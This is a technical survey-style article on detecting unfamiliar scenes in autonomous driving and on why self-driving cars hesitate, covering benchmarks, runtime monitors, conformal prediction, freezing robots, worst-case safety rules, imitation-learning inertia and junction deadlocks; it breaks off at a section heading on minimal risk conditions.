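Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan are the standard benchmarks for finding unusual objects in street images. The detector must mark every pixel that belongs to an object outside the usual classes. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), Fishyscapes uses synthetic objects, while the RoadAnomaly21 images in SegmentMeIfYouCan contain real objects outside the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a common training set.

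Specialized methods now achieve nearly perfect scores on parts of these benchmarks. On the Static part of Fishyscapes, maximum softmax has an FPR95 of 23.3%, compared with 0.27% for the method in *OoDDINO* (2025). On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 2.9%. The older softmax and Mahalanobis scores do much worse on that track. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that both properly located fewer than 15% of RoadAnomaly21's objects by the benchmark's combined measure, while methods that first divide the image into object-shaped masks did much better.

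AUROC can be misleading here because odd objects cover only a small part of each image. A score can rank most odd pixels above most ordinary ones and still flag far more ordinary pixels than odd ones. On Fishyscapes Static, for example, maximum softmax has an AUROC of 93.1% but an average precision of only 26.8%. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that are odd, averaged over all thresholds.

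A near-perfect score on these benchmarks also doesn't show whether a system would detect that a junction with unlit traffic signals is unfamiliar, because every object there belongs to a known class.

### Tests with odd traffic situations

Some researchers look for unusual movement instead. Guo and Su (2025) point out in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that planners act on predictions of how traffic will move, so a check that inspects single images can miss a bad prediction.

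The method of De Vita and colleagues splits a vehicle's observed path in half and predicts the second half from the first. The second half is already known, so the error can be calculated immediately. The unfamiliarity score is the size of the error's gradient, which measures how strongly the network's last hidden layer would have to change to fit the observed movement. On the Shifts dataset, where the test drives include cities and weather absent from training, the method achieved an AUROC of 71.0%, against 56.8% for the best earlier method. The calculation took about 3 milliseconds.

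In a simple simulator, the same score separated safe intersection crossings from those that would end in a collision one second later, with an AUROC of 96.1%, compared with about 65% for autoencoders. This task was easier than detecting unfamiliar traffic in general, because the monitor was trained only on safe episodes and half the test episodes ended in crashes. On a third dataset, Argoverse, unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. An operator would need to know which way the score moves to set a threshold safely.

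Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, watch forecast errors accumulate over time. Their monitor groups the errors into blocks and measures how far each block departs from the normal pattern, D_k. It then updates a running total:

W_k = max(0, W_(k−1) + D_k − ζ)

The constant ζ allows for ordinary variation, and the monitor raises an alarm when W_k exceeds a threshold b. In the accompanying theorems, the upper limit on the delay grows in proportion to b, while the guaranteed average time between false alarms grows exponentially in b. Accepting a slightly longer delay can therefore prevent many false alarms.

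Intersections make this task harder because forecast errors there jump between low and high levels even in normal traffic. Guo and Su put the probability of such a switch at 0.15 per time step for cars following one another on a highway, 0.50 at intersections with signals and 0.88 at those without. Their monitor had an AUROC of 93% and an FPR95 of 24% on highways, compared with 84% and 39% in dense Beijing traffic. The monitor also needs time, because a forecast's error can't be measured until the other road users have moved, and each block contains 50 errors, which take five seconds to collect at ten per second.

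Guo and Su created unfamiliar scenes by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre, which raised forecast error by 148% on average. Neither this test nor Shifts separates changes in traffic rules from other kinds of unfamiliarity. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving scenes, comes closer because it has a category for dark or flashing traffic signals and people directing traffic. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, finds such clips by describing each scene and selecting only those whose unusual elements materially affect the car.

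### Monitors built on language models

Language models have read about power cuts and traffic officers even if a company's driving data contain few of either. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, used this knowledge in two stages. A fast stage turns a list of the objects in view into an embedding, a vector e_t that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored vectors e_i from ordinary drives. In the simplest version, the score is:

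s(e_t) = −max_i (e_i · e_t) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e_t‖)

The score is high if nothing similar to the current scene has come up before. An alarm starts the slow stage, in which a larger model checks whether the anomaly is dangerous. Meanwhile, the planner keeps several escape routes open, which usually requires slowing down.

The researchers tested several fast monitors on simulated drives that included scenes such as a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. The best text version detected 95% of the anomalies, but it worked from a correct list of objects, which a real perception system cannot guarantee. A version that used CLIP, a model that embeds images directly, did nearly as well. But when its stored images came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% because streets that merely looked new set it off, as would happen to a fleet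 entering a new city.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller vision-language model on practice clips for the British driving test. They cut its response time from about 25 seconds to half a second, fast enough for a monitor that runs once or twice a second. Compressing the model's weights with a different four-bit format reduced detection on video from 77.3% to 10.6%, although that format had done well on still images.

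A monitor can also check the car's response instead of the scene. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to determine from part of a clip whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compared that answer with what the car did. Braking for a stop sign on a billboard counts as an anomaly, as does driving over a fire hose in use. The monitor was right on 83.0% of 235 generated clips.

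| Monitor | Detected | False alarms | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, text embeddings (Mistral) | 95% | 5% | 0.32 s |
| Sinha and colleagues, image embeddings (CLIP) | 86% | 5% | – |
| The same, with stored images from other routes | 99% | 57% | – |
| Runwal and colleagues, video | 77.3% | 46.7% | 0.49 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues, action check | 77.3% | 12.0% | 46.9 s (median, variant run) |

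The rows come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the monitors. The action check's delay comes from a nearly identical run, in which the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a hazard. It is better at recognizing unnecessary stops than dangerous moves. A delay of 47 seconds is far too long to prevent a collision, but the monitor could still help a car that has been standing at a dark signal for several minutes. The clips came from only 15 families of scenarios, and one family, involving road murals, caused half of that run's errors.

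### The base-rate problem

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also falsely flags 5% of familiar ones, like the best text monitor in the table. In a million scenes, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar scenes and 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar ones, which is about 526 false alarms for every true one.

A car that stopped at every alarm would stop needlessly on about 40% of trips, assuming ten junctions per trip and one independent decision at each. For false alarms to be no more common than true ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 familiar scenes.

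False alarms make up a smaller share of all alarms in test sets than they would on the road, because test sets contain far more anomalies. In the video test by Runwal and colleagues, about 27% of the segments showed a hazard, and 37.8% of alarms were correct. If only one segment in 10,000 showed a hazard, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 6,000 false alarms for every correct one.

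Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. This helps only a little, because false alarms, like missed detections, tend to persist from frame to frame. For example, a strange-looking shopfront that triggers a false alarm is likely to trigger another at the next check.

Having a different kind of model check each alarm is more promising. In a text-based test with an air taxi, the slow stage of Sinha and colleagues' monitor, which used GPT-4, acted on 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. At those rates, 526 false alarms per true one would fall to about 59, which is still too many if each one stops the car.

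The detection rate in such calculations is also less certain than the false-alarm rate. A company can measure false alarms during ordinary driving, but *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that no representative sample of unknown situations exists. A detection rate of 95% therefore applies only to the anomalies that the testers chose to include.

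### Whether unfamiliarity affects the driving

Most unfamiliar scenes do not call for any response. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should therefore check whether unfamiliar input will degrade the performance of the whole system. In their example, a delivery drone fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown species and a nearby tree. The drone is likely to hit the tree, even though the bird may be statistically stranger.

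A perception error that the planner can handle in one situation may cause a collision in another, depending on speed, distance and the available alternatives. A network can also fail on rare inputs from the same distribution as its training data, not only on inputs from outside it. Sinha and colleagues therefore conclude that a monitor should draw on information from the whole driving system and that engineers should design it together with the fallback it triggers.

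In experiments on image data, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. Their paper, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposes grading monitors by the wrong predictions they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions for aircraft landing systems. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) found in *Hazard or Anomaly?* that a simple safe-or-unsafe test can hide whether a vision-language model has recognized a danger or merely reacted to something odd.

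Several recent monitors predict driving failures directly. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the internal representations of end-to-end driving networks in simulation. For one network, it predicted serious failures up to two seconds ahead with an AUROC of 83.3%, compared with 71.5% for a check on whether successive plans were consistent. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that monitors may not need access to internal representations. For another planner, a monitor using internal features predicted large path errors with an AUROC of 86.8%, while one using only the car's own motion, route command and planned path reached 92.4%.

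The main objection is that these monitors need examples of failure to learn from, whereas a score for strangeness needs only recordings of ordinary driving. Liang and colleagues' monitor still worked on new routes, but a new route is a milder test than a new kind of failure. A failure predictor is also a trained network, so it can be wrong with high confidence in an unfamiliar scene. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that early failure monitors were often heuristic or impossible to verify under distribution shift. An odd object that is harmless now may also matter a few seconds later, when the car has turned towards it.

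The system-level view has the stronger case for deciding whether a car should stop, because strange scenes are too common for the car to stop at every one. Detecting strangeness is still useful as a first filter that takes little computation and makes the car slow slightly or starts a closer check. It also helps developers choose which recordings to label for retraining, where a false alarm wastes only a little of someone's time.

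### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction and, under certain conditions, guarantees how often the margin will contain the true value. It does not flag unfamiliar scenes.

In the common "split" version, engineers set aside n examples that the network did not train on and calculate an error score for each, such as the distance between a car's predicted and actual position. For a permitted miss rate α, they take q, the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input x, the prediction set contains every outcome y whose score would be no larger than q:

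C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q }

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 4 metres, the system draws a circle with a 4-metre radius around each predicted position. The error on a new example is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This reasoning works for any network, although a worse network produces larger circles.

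The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means the new example and the calibration examples could swap places without changing their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If pedestrians move less predictably during a power cut, the new error is more likely to rank near the top, and the circle contains the true position less than 90% of the time. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that the standard method can then produce misleading prediction sets.

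Even without any shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all traffic. The overall figure can be good even if the circles miss every time at dark signals, as with the expected calibration error.

Different predictors are sensitive to different shifts. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a simple forecast that assumes constant speed and direction. Its 90th-percentile error was nearly the same in Boston (23.9 metres) and Singapore (23.7 metres). The researchers therefore examined a different shift, calibrating on cars driving straight and testing on cars that turn, which a straight-line forecast misses. In one example, the calibrated margin around the predicted position grew from about 1 metre after half a second to 27 metres after six seconds. A circle that wide may contain the car's true position, but it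 can also cover an entire junction, leaving the planner no gap to enter.

Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee by giving more influence to calibration examples that resemble current conditions. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as:

w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x)

Weighting the examples works for covariate shift if the weights are correct, but it does not help when the right answer for a given input has changed. It also fails for truly unfamiliar scenes, where p_train(x) is close to zero and there are hardly any examples to weight. Robust versions enlarge the margin to cover any shift up to a chosen size. In *When Environments Shift* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the real shift stays within that limit, which engineers must set before they know what the car will encounter.

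The car's own driving can also cause a distribution shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) shows that a planner using conformal margins changes how other road users behave, which makes its calibration less reliable. If wide margins make a car brake earlier for pedestrians, pedestrians may start stepping out sooner, and the recordings used to set those margins no longer match how they behave.

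## How uncertainty turns into hesitation

A self-driving car may stand at an intersection for no visible reason because its predictions of what other road users will do are too uncertain, or because it has made a confident but wrong prediction. Safety rules that assume the worst case, driving habits copied from training data, and a standoff in which the car and another road user each wait for the other to go can all produce the same stop. A fix for one of these causes may not help with another.

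### A gap that is long enough but too uncertain

Suppose a car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic. The turn takes 6 seconds, and the planner expects the next oncoming car in 8. The planner accepts a 1% chance that this car will arrive before the turn is complete. If the arrival time T follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of σ, that chance is:

P(T < 6) = Φ((6 − 8) / σ)

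Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5 seconds, the oncoming car would have to arrive four standard deviations early, which has a probability of about 0.003%, so the planner goes. If σ is 1.5 seconds, the car only has to arrive 1.33 standard deviations early. The probability rises to 9.1% and the planner waits, although the expected gap is still 8 seconds. The planner switches from going to waiting at a σ of about 0.86 seconds.

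An unfamiliar scene can easily widen σ that much. When the signals are dark, for example, an oncoming driver may stop, slow down or drive straight through. The planner then needs a longer expected gap before it will go, 9.5 seconds instead of 7.2. If oncoming cars pass at random at a rate of λ per second, the average wait for a gap of τ seconds is:

W = (e^(λτ) − 1) / λ − τ

If an oncoming car arrives every five seconds on average, the wait grows from about 9 to 19 seconds. If one arrives every three seconds on average, it grows from about 23 to 58 seconds.

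Some specifications leave σ out. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) ranks the unprotected left turn as the most safety-critical of 21 driving behaviours. Under its rule, the car turns if the oncoming car is at least a fixed time away. This threshold is the same for both cases above, so if engineers set it high enough for the uncertain case, the car waits needlessly in the other.

Long time margins also do not guarantee safety. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 273 unprotected left turns. Autoware collided in seven and failed the test. Yet in 245 of the 266 runs without a collision, it was rated "Ultra-Conservative" for how much time it kept between itself and a possible collision.

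### The freezing robot problem

Each additional road user increases the chance that somebody will be in the way. Suppose two hundred people are standing in a junction, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of stepping into the car's path. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. For the planner to estimate that chance at below 1%, it would need to estimate each person's chance at below about 0.005%.

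Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this difficulty in 2010 as the freezing robot problem, which Trautman (2013) explains in full in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. A robot predicts each person's movement separately and avoids everywhere that person might be. These areas grow as the robot predicts further ahead, until together they cover every path. The robot then stops or makes a long detour, which can be dangerous. In one dining-hall run, a robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people.

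Narrower predictions seem the obvious cure, but Trautman argues that they help only in sparse crowds. Suppose the robot knows everyone's future path exactly. It then chooses its own path f_R to minimize a cost c, which rises with the length of the path and with collisions:

J(f_R) = c(f_R, z_1, …, z_n)

The planner treats the paths z_1 to z_n as fixed, so each additional person takes up some of the limited space, and the lowest achievable cost keeps rising. Uncertainty makes this worse but does not cause it. Because the planner does not account for people reacting to the robot, even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can block it, although in reality they would move apart to let it through.

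Trautman's argument is about crowds, so it does not apply every time a car waits because it is uncertain. In the left-turn example, a better forecast of the single oncoming car would be enough to make the planner go. In a junction full of people, the car also has to predict how they will respond when it moves, so a better forecast of that kind would not be enough.

### Worst-case rules

Some planners do not weigh probabilities at all. They assume the worst behaviour that other road users could reasonably show, and move only if no collision could follow. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. It formalizes five common-sense rules:

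- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For a car following another at speeds v_r and v_f, the smallest safe distance is:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at b_max, while the car behind accelerates at a_acc during its response time ρ and then brakes at b_min or harder. If both cars are travelling at 30 mph, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a_acc, b_min and b_max are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 23.6 metres. If the planner assumes the car in front could stop instantly, the distance grows to 34.8 metres.

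A car that has stopped must not start again while the distance is unsafe. This rule prevents collisions as long as its assumptions hold, but a pessimistic assumption can keep the car stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that permit agile driving, because over-defensive cars confuse other drivers and block traffic. They proposed that regulators set the parameters.

Junctions are harder because the car must either be able to stop before the paths cross or be sure of clearing the area in time. Wang, Fernandez and Stiller extended RSS to such cases in *Learning Safe and Human-like High-level Decisions for Unsignalized Intersections*. At a pedestrian crossing, their rule assumes that a person with priority may set off at any moment at 5.02 metres per second, the 99th percentile of pedestrian speeds in their data. The car must be clear half a second before the person could arrive.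 If it needs 3 seconds to clear the crossing, it will be held back by anyone within 17.6 metres whom the rule counts as a possible crosser, including two neighbours chatting on the pavement. Using the highest recorded pedestrian speed, an implausible 15.07 metres per second, would have increased that distance to 53 metres.

A self-driving car can wait indefinitely to turn when it cannot see all the oncoming traffic. Shetty, in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, considers a left turn in which a queue of oncoming cars hides the lane beyond it. In the worst case, a car is just out of sight in that lane, and its driver could stop in time only if travelling below 17 mph. A typical speed limit is 30 mph, so a planner that must rule out the worst case never turns. Shetty also calculated that the self-driving car would have to watch the traffic for more than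 seven minutes to be confident enough that few cars use the hidden lane.

Shetty concludes that cars need information from outside the vehicle, such as from a roadside sensor 50 metres from the junction. This would solve the problem only at junctions with such a sensor. The calculation also assumes that the car commits to the whole turn at once, whereas human drivers usually edge forward until they can see the hidden lane.

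### Causal confusion and the inertia problem

A network that learns by imitation can stop even without a safety rule or a wide forecast. It learns to copy what a human driver did in each recorded moment, but the recordings do not include the driver's reasons. The network may therefore rely on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it, an error known as causal confusion. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a classic example, in which the network can see the brake indicator on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the driver is braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and ignores the hazard that made the driver brake.

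*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that drove using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's own speed. In the recordings it learned from, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next moment, for instance because it is waiting at a red light. The network learned to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which the paper calls the inertia problem.

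The researchers trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and tested them in the CARLA simulator in empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, and networks trained on only 10 hours produced most of the best results. The extra hours contained far more ordinary waiting and cruising than new situations, so they strengthened the false association.

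The random seed used in training also affected how the networks behaved in dense traffic. Of two networks with the same design and data but different seeds, one crashed more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger.

#### A stop with no uncertainty behind it

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while the system records ten frames per second. The driver stays put after 299 of the 300 frames and starts after one. A network that has learned only that stopped cars stay stopped is right for 99.7% of the frames and wrong only when the car should go. If its confidence is also 99.7%, it is even well calibrated for stopped cars.

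An uncertainty monitor would not detect a problem. The entropy of a 99.7% to 0.3% prediction is about 0.02, compared with 0.69 for an even split. An ensemble would not help if all its networks had learned the same tendency. A score for unfamiliar input would also stay low, because a car stopped at an empty junction with a green light is an ordinary scene.

This is confident-looking hesitation, in which observers or the system's own monitors mistake a stop caused by misunderstanding the scene for deliberate caution. The calculation is based on how imitation learning works; Codevilla and colleagues measured stalls but did not measure confidence. A dark signal may make the problem worse because the network never gets the green light that would normally prompt it to start. To catch such a stop, a monitor has to compare the car's action with the scene, as the action check of Adejumo and colleagues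 does, or detect that the car has been standing for a long time without an identified cause.

#### Attempts to remove the false cue

Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to drive and to estimate the car's speed from the image. The added task made the network more likely to use visual cues, such as traffic lights and free space, instead of relying on the speed reading. Some cars still got stuck. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% in empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

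Hiding the misleading input is another option. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), an earlier driving network, ChauffeurNet, randomly dropped the car's past motion during training. However, a network may rely on a substitute. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, a network that could no longer copy its last velocity command relied on the measured velocity instead. Hiding a car's speed also removes useful information, since the network of Codevilla and colleagues needed speed to learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed.

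Reinforcement learning addresses hesitation by rewarding the car for arriving, a reward it cannot earn if it never starts. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) found that a planner trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning was more adaptable than one trained by imitation alone. The drawback is that the car must practise in a simulator, where other road users may not react as real ones would. A robotics paper from November 2026, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, still describes these errors as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

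### Deadlock at an all-way stop

Several cars can also keep one another waiting. At a US all-way stop, drivers go in order of arrival, and when two arrive together, the one on the left yields. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so none has priority. *A-DRIVE* (2022) calls this a deadlock, where each vehicle is waiting for another. Deadlocks can also happen at merging points, single-track lanes and construction zones, and human drivers get into them too. Waiting longer sometimes cannot end a deadlock, because a car has stopped beyond its line and must reverse before anyone can pass.

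People usually settle who goes first with a wave or a small movement forward. Self-driving cars that are all waiting for another to move first have no such way to settle it, especially if they run the same software. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) identifies a deadlock when every vehicle is standing still and the forecasts of what the vehicles will do are exactly right. Each car correctly predicts that the others will wait, so, as with inertia, there is no uncertainty for a monitor to detect.

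According to the paper, fixed rules alone cannot rule out such standoffs, so it adds a random element. A car that has detected a deadlock starts with a probability of 0.25 at each step. If four cars do this independently, exactly one starts in 42% of steps and none in 32%. In the other 26%, two or more start together and have to resolve the conflict while moving.

### CARNOVEL and planning with an ensemble

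In 2020, Filos, Tigas and colleagues, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested whether a car could use its uncertainty to choose a better path, instead of merely raising an alarm. They trained several networks to estimate how likely a human expert would be to follow a given path. Their method, robust imitative planning, scores each candidate path y with every network k and chooses:

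y* = arg max_y [ min_k log q_k(y | x) + log p(goal | y) ]

The first term is the lowest score that any network gives the path, and the second favours paths that lead to the destination. A milder version replaces the lowest score with the average. Suppose three networks score one path −1, −1 and −8, and all three score another path −4. The first path has the better average, −3.3 against −4, but the worst-case version chooses the second because no network scores it as very unlikely.

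To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a benchmark in CARLA. They trained the networks on a rule-based autopilot's driving in one simulated town, then tested them on roundabouts, hills, turns that were not right angles and a busy town, with ten trials for each pair of start and destination. A run succeeded if the car arrived without an infraction. The table compares the two versions with a similar planner that used a single network, and with an older imitation method that received the true state of the simulation instead of sensor data.

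| Task (trials) | Single network | True simulator state | Ensemble, average | Ensemble, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns (70) | 74.3% | 2.9% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Hills (40) | 70.0% | 5.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Roundabouts (50) | 20.0% | 0% | 38.0% | 42.0% |
| Busy town (110) | 47.1% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 62.7% |

The ensembles beat the single network on every task. On unfamiliar road shapes, they also did far better than the method with perfect knowledge of the scene, which shows that a planner can fail badly even with perfect perception. In the busy town, where the difficulty was traffic, that method did as well as the ensembles. The success rate in roundabouts remained below half.

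Filos and colleagues also examined 50 crashes per method and found that disagreement among the networks four seconds before a crash was a useful warning. In another version, high disagreement triggered a request for the autopilot to demonstrate, and the car learned from the demonstration. The car's success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but the researchers warned that this version needed many examples and could lose earlier skills.

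CARNOVEL was an early test of whether driving networks can recover from unfamiliar scenes, but it is less useful for studying hesitation. It counted a run as failed whether the car crashed or never arrived, and none of its tasks changed the traffic rules. Ensembles later had weak results on the Shifts dataset, which weakened the case for treating disagreement among their models as a warning. The newer Fail2Drive benchmark added a check for needless stops, which CARNOVEL lacked.

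### Planning for other people's reactions

Trautman's remedy for freezing is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The model starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, then multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) × Π_i p(f_i | z_i)

For every pair of agents at every moment, ψ contains the factor 1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²), where d is the distance between them and h sets the safety margin. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. Futures in which two agents collide therefore get almost no weight, and most of the weight goes to futures in which at least one agent makes room.

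Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The best version of the joint model did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely, at densities of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), which combined reinforcement learning with forecasts of pedestrian movement, reduced freezing by up to 48%.

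Expecting cooperation is dangerous when it does not come. Trautman rejected a model in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive. The joint model lets observations override the expectation, so the robot steers around a person who does not yield. A slow indoor robot has time for that correction, but a car at 30 mph covers more than 13 metres in a second. Cars can therefore rely on this method only at low speed or with a wide margin.

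A car can also test whether other drivers will cooperate. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), a simulated car begins an unprotected left turn cautiously and uses the oncoming driver's response to judge whether that driver will yield. Over 20 runs, it had no collisions and one deadlock. In the paper's illustrated example, one competing planner got stuck, and another waited until the oncoming car had passed. The result is promising, but 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

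Game theory treats the same turn as a decision by two drivers. The turning driver can turn or wait, and the oncoming driver can keep going or slow down. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither driver gains by changing their choice alone. Either the turning driver turns and the oncoming driver slows down, or the turning driver waits and the oncoming driver keeps going. If the drivers expect different outcomes, both may wait or both may go. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes earlier work that removed this ambiguity with a Stackelberg game, in which one driver, the leader, chooses first and the other responds. The car then has to judge correctly who the leader is and what the other driver wants. If the leader is inattentive, that judgement may be wrong.

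### Creeping forward

McGill and colleagues' planner makes the car creep forward to see more, and worst-case planners may have to do the same. Wang and colleagues found that a car following worst-case rules could stop at a point where it was unable to confirm that the junction was clear and would see no more by waiting. They therefore let it advance at about 1 metre per second, even into the area where paths cross. They judge this to be compatible with RSS, but that does not follow from the original proof.

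When a car creeps forward to see past an obstruction, most of the gain in visibility comes at the end of the manoeuvre. Suppose a parked van blocks the view of the main road from a side road. The car's roof sensor is 4 metres to the side of the van's corner and 3 metres behind the line of the van's outer edge, and the centre of the nearest traffic lane is 2 metres beyond that line. By similar triangles, the sensor can see 6.7 metres along the lane. After the car has crept forward 2 metres, it can see 12 metres, and after another 0.75 metres, 36 metres.

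If the bumper is 2 metres ahead of the sensor, the bumper is almost in the middle of the lane by the time the sensor has a view of the road. Side-facing sensors near the bumper would provide that view earlier. Without them, the car has to enter the lane before it can see traffic, and it relies on approaching drivers to notice it.

A self-driving car stopped at a traffic light that is out may detect every other car and still be unable to predict who will go first. Creeping forward would not improve its already clear view, but the small movement might prompt the other drivers to respond.

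Engineers can also accept smaller margins. Wang and colleagues examined 4,057 crossings by human drivers and calculated the time margin each would have had if the car with priority had accelerated as hard as possible. The margin was more than one second in 61.6% of crossings and more than half a second in 81.4%. A planner that requires a full second would reject more than a third of the crossings that people made. Wang and colleagues chose half a second, and noted that a margin of zero would be safe under their assumptions but might make other drivers feel endangered.

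### Releasing a car that has waited too long

A timer could let a car proceed after it has been stopped for a set time. This would suit a deadlock or an inertia failure, where the car could have gone all along. Two cars with identical timers would start together, so the delays need to vary. If each of two cars picks a random delay between 2 and 6 seconds and takes one second to notice that the other has moved, both will start in 44% of cases. Spreading the delays over 20 seconds reduces this to about 10% but makes the average wait much longer.

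The time a car has spent waiting is not evidence that a hidden lane is empty. A timer should therefore only start a new check or permit a slow advance that the car can abandon, and should not override a detected hazard. Waymo's recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses shows that rules favouring movement also carry risks.

### Reasoning models for rare scenes

Since 2025, researchers have also tried to give planners explicit reasons for stopping or going. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that generates a chain of causes before it plans a path. Its training data link each driving decision to a reason visible in the scene. In principle this addresses causal confusion, because a network that must output a reason for staying stopped may detect that the light has turned green.

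Reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning by 45%, as graded by another AI model, and the agreement between its reasoning and its actions by 37%. The second figure matters more for hesitation, because a model could correctly write that the way is clear and still not move. Neither figure measures how often the car stops needlessly.

*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tied each explanation to particular objects in the image. Its dataset has 416,119 annotated frames from rare driving scenes. Training eight models on it improved their predicted paths and shortened their explanations, which saved an average of 0.32 seconds per frame. A car at 30 mph travels 4.3 metres in that time. A slow answer does less harm when the car is already stopped, so resolving a long wait may be one of the best uses for such models.

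Better path prediction is weak evidence that a model hesitates less. Tests usually compare the planned path with what a human driver did in a recording, and in most recorded moments a stopped car stays stopped. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* cites work in which a simple network that relied on the car's own motion outscored much more complex planners. A model with the inertia problem can therefore score well on recordings but fail to start moving when it controls the car.

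## Stopping and asking for remote help

A driverless vehicle that cannot interpret a scene can continue slowly, pull over, stop in its lane or ask a remote human for advice. It often combines these options. At a dark traffic signal, for example, it may stop in its lane and wait there until the human answers. Continuing slowly requires some understanding of the scene, pulling over requires free kerb space, and asking for advice requires a working network and somebody free to reply.

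### Minimal risk condition

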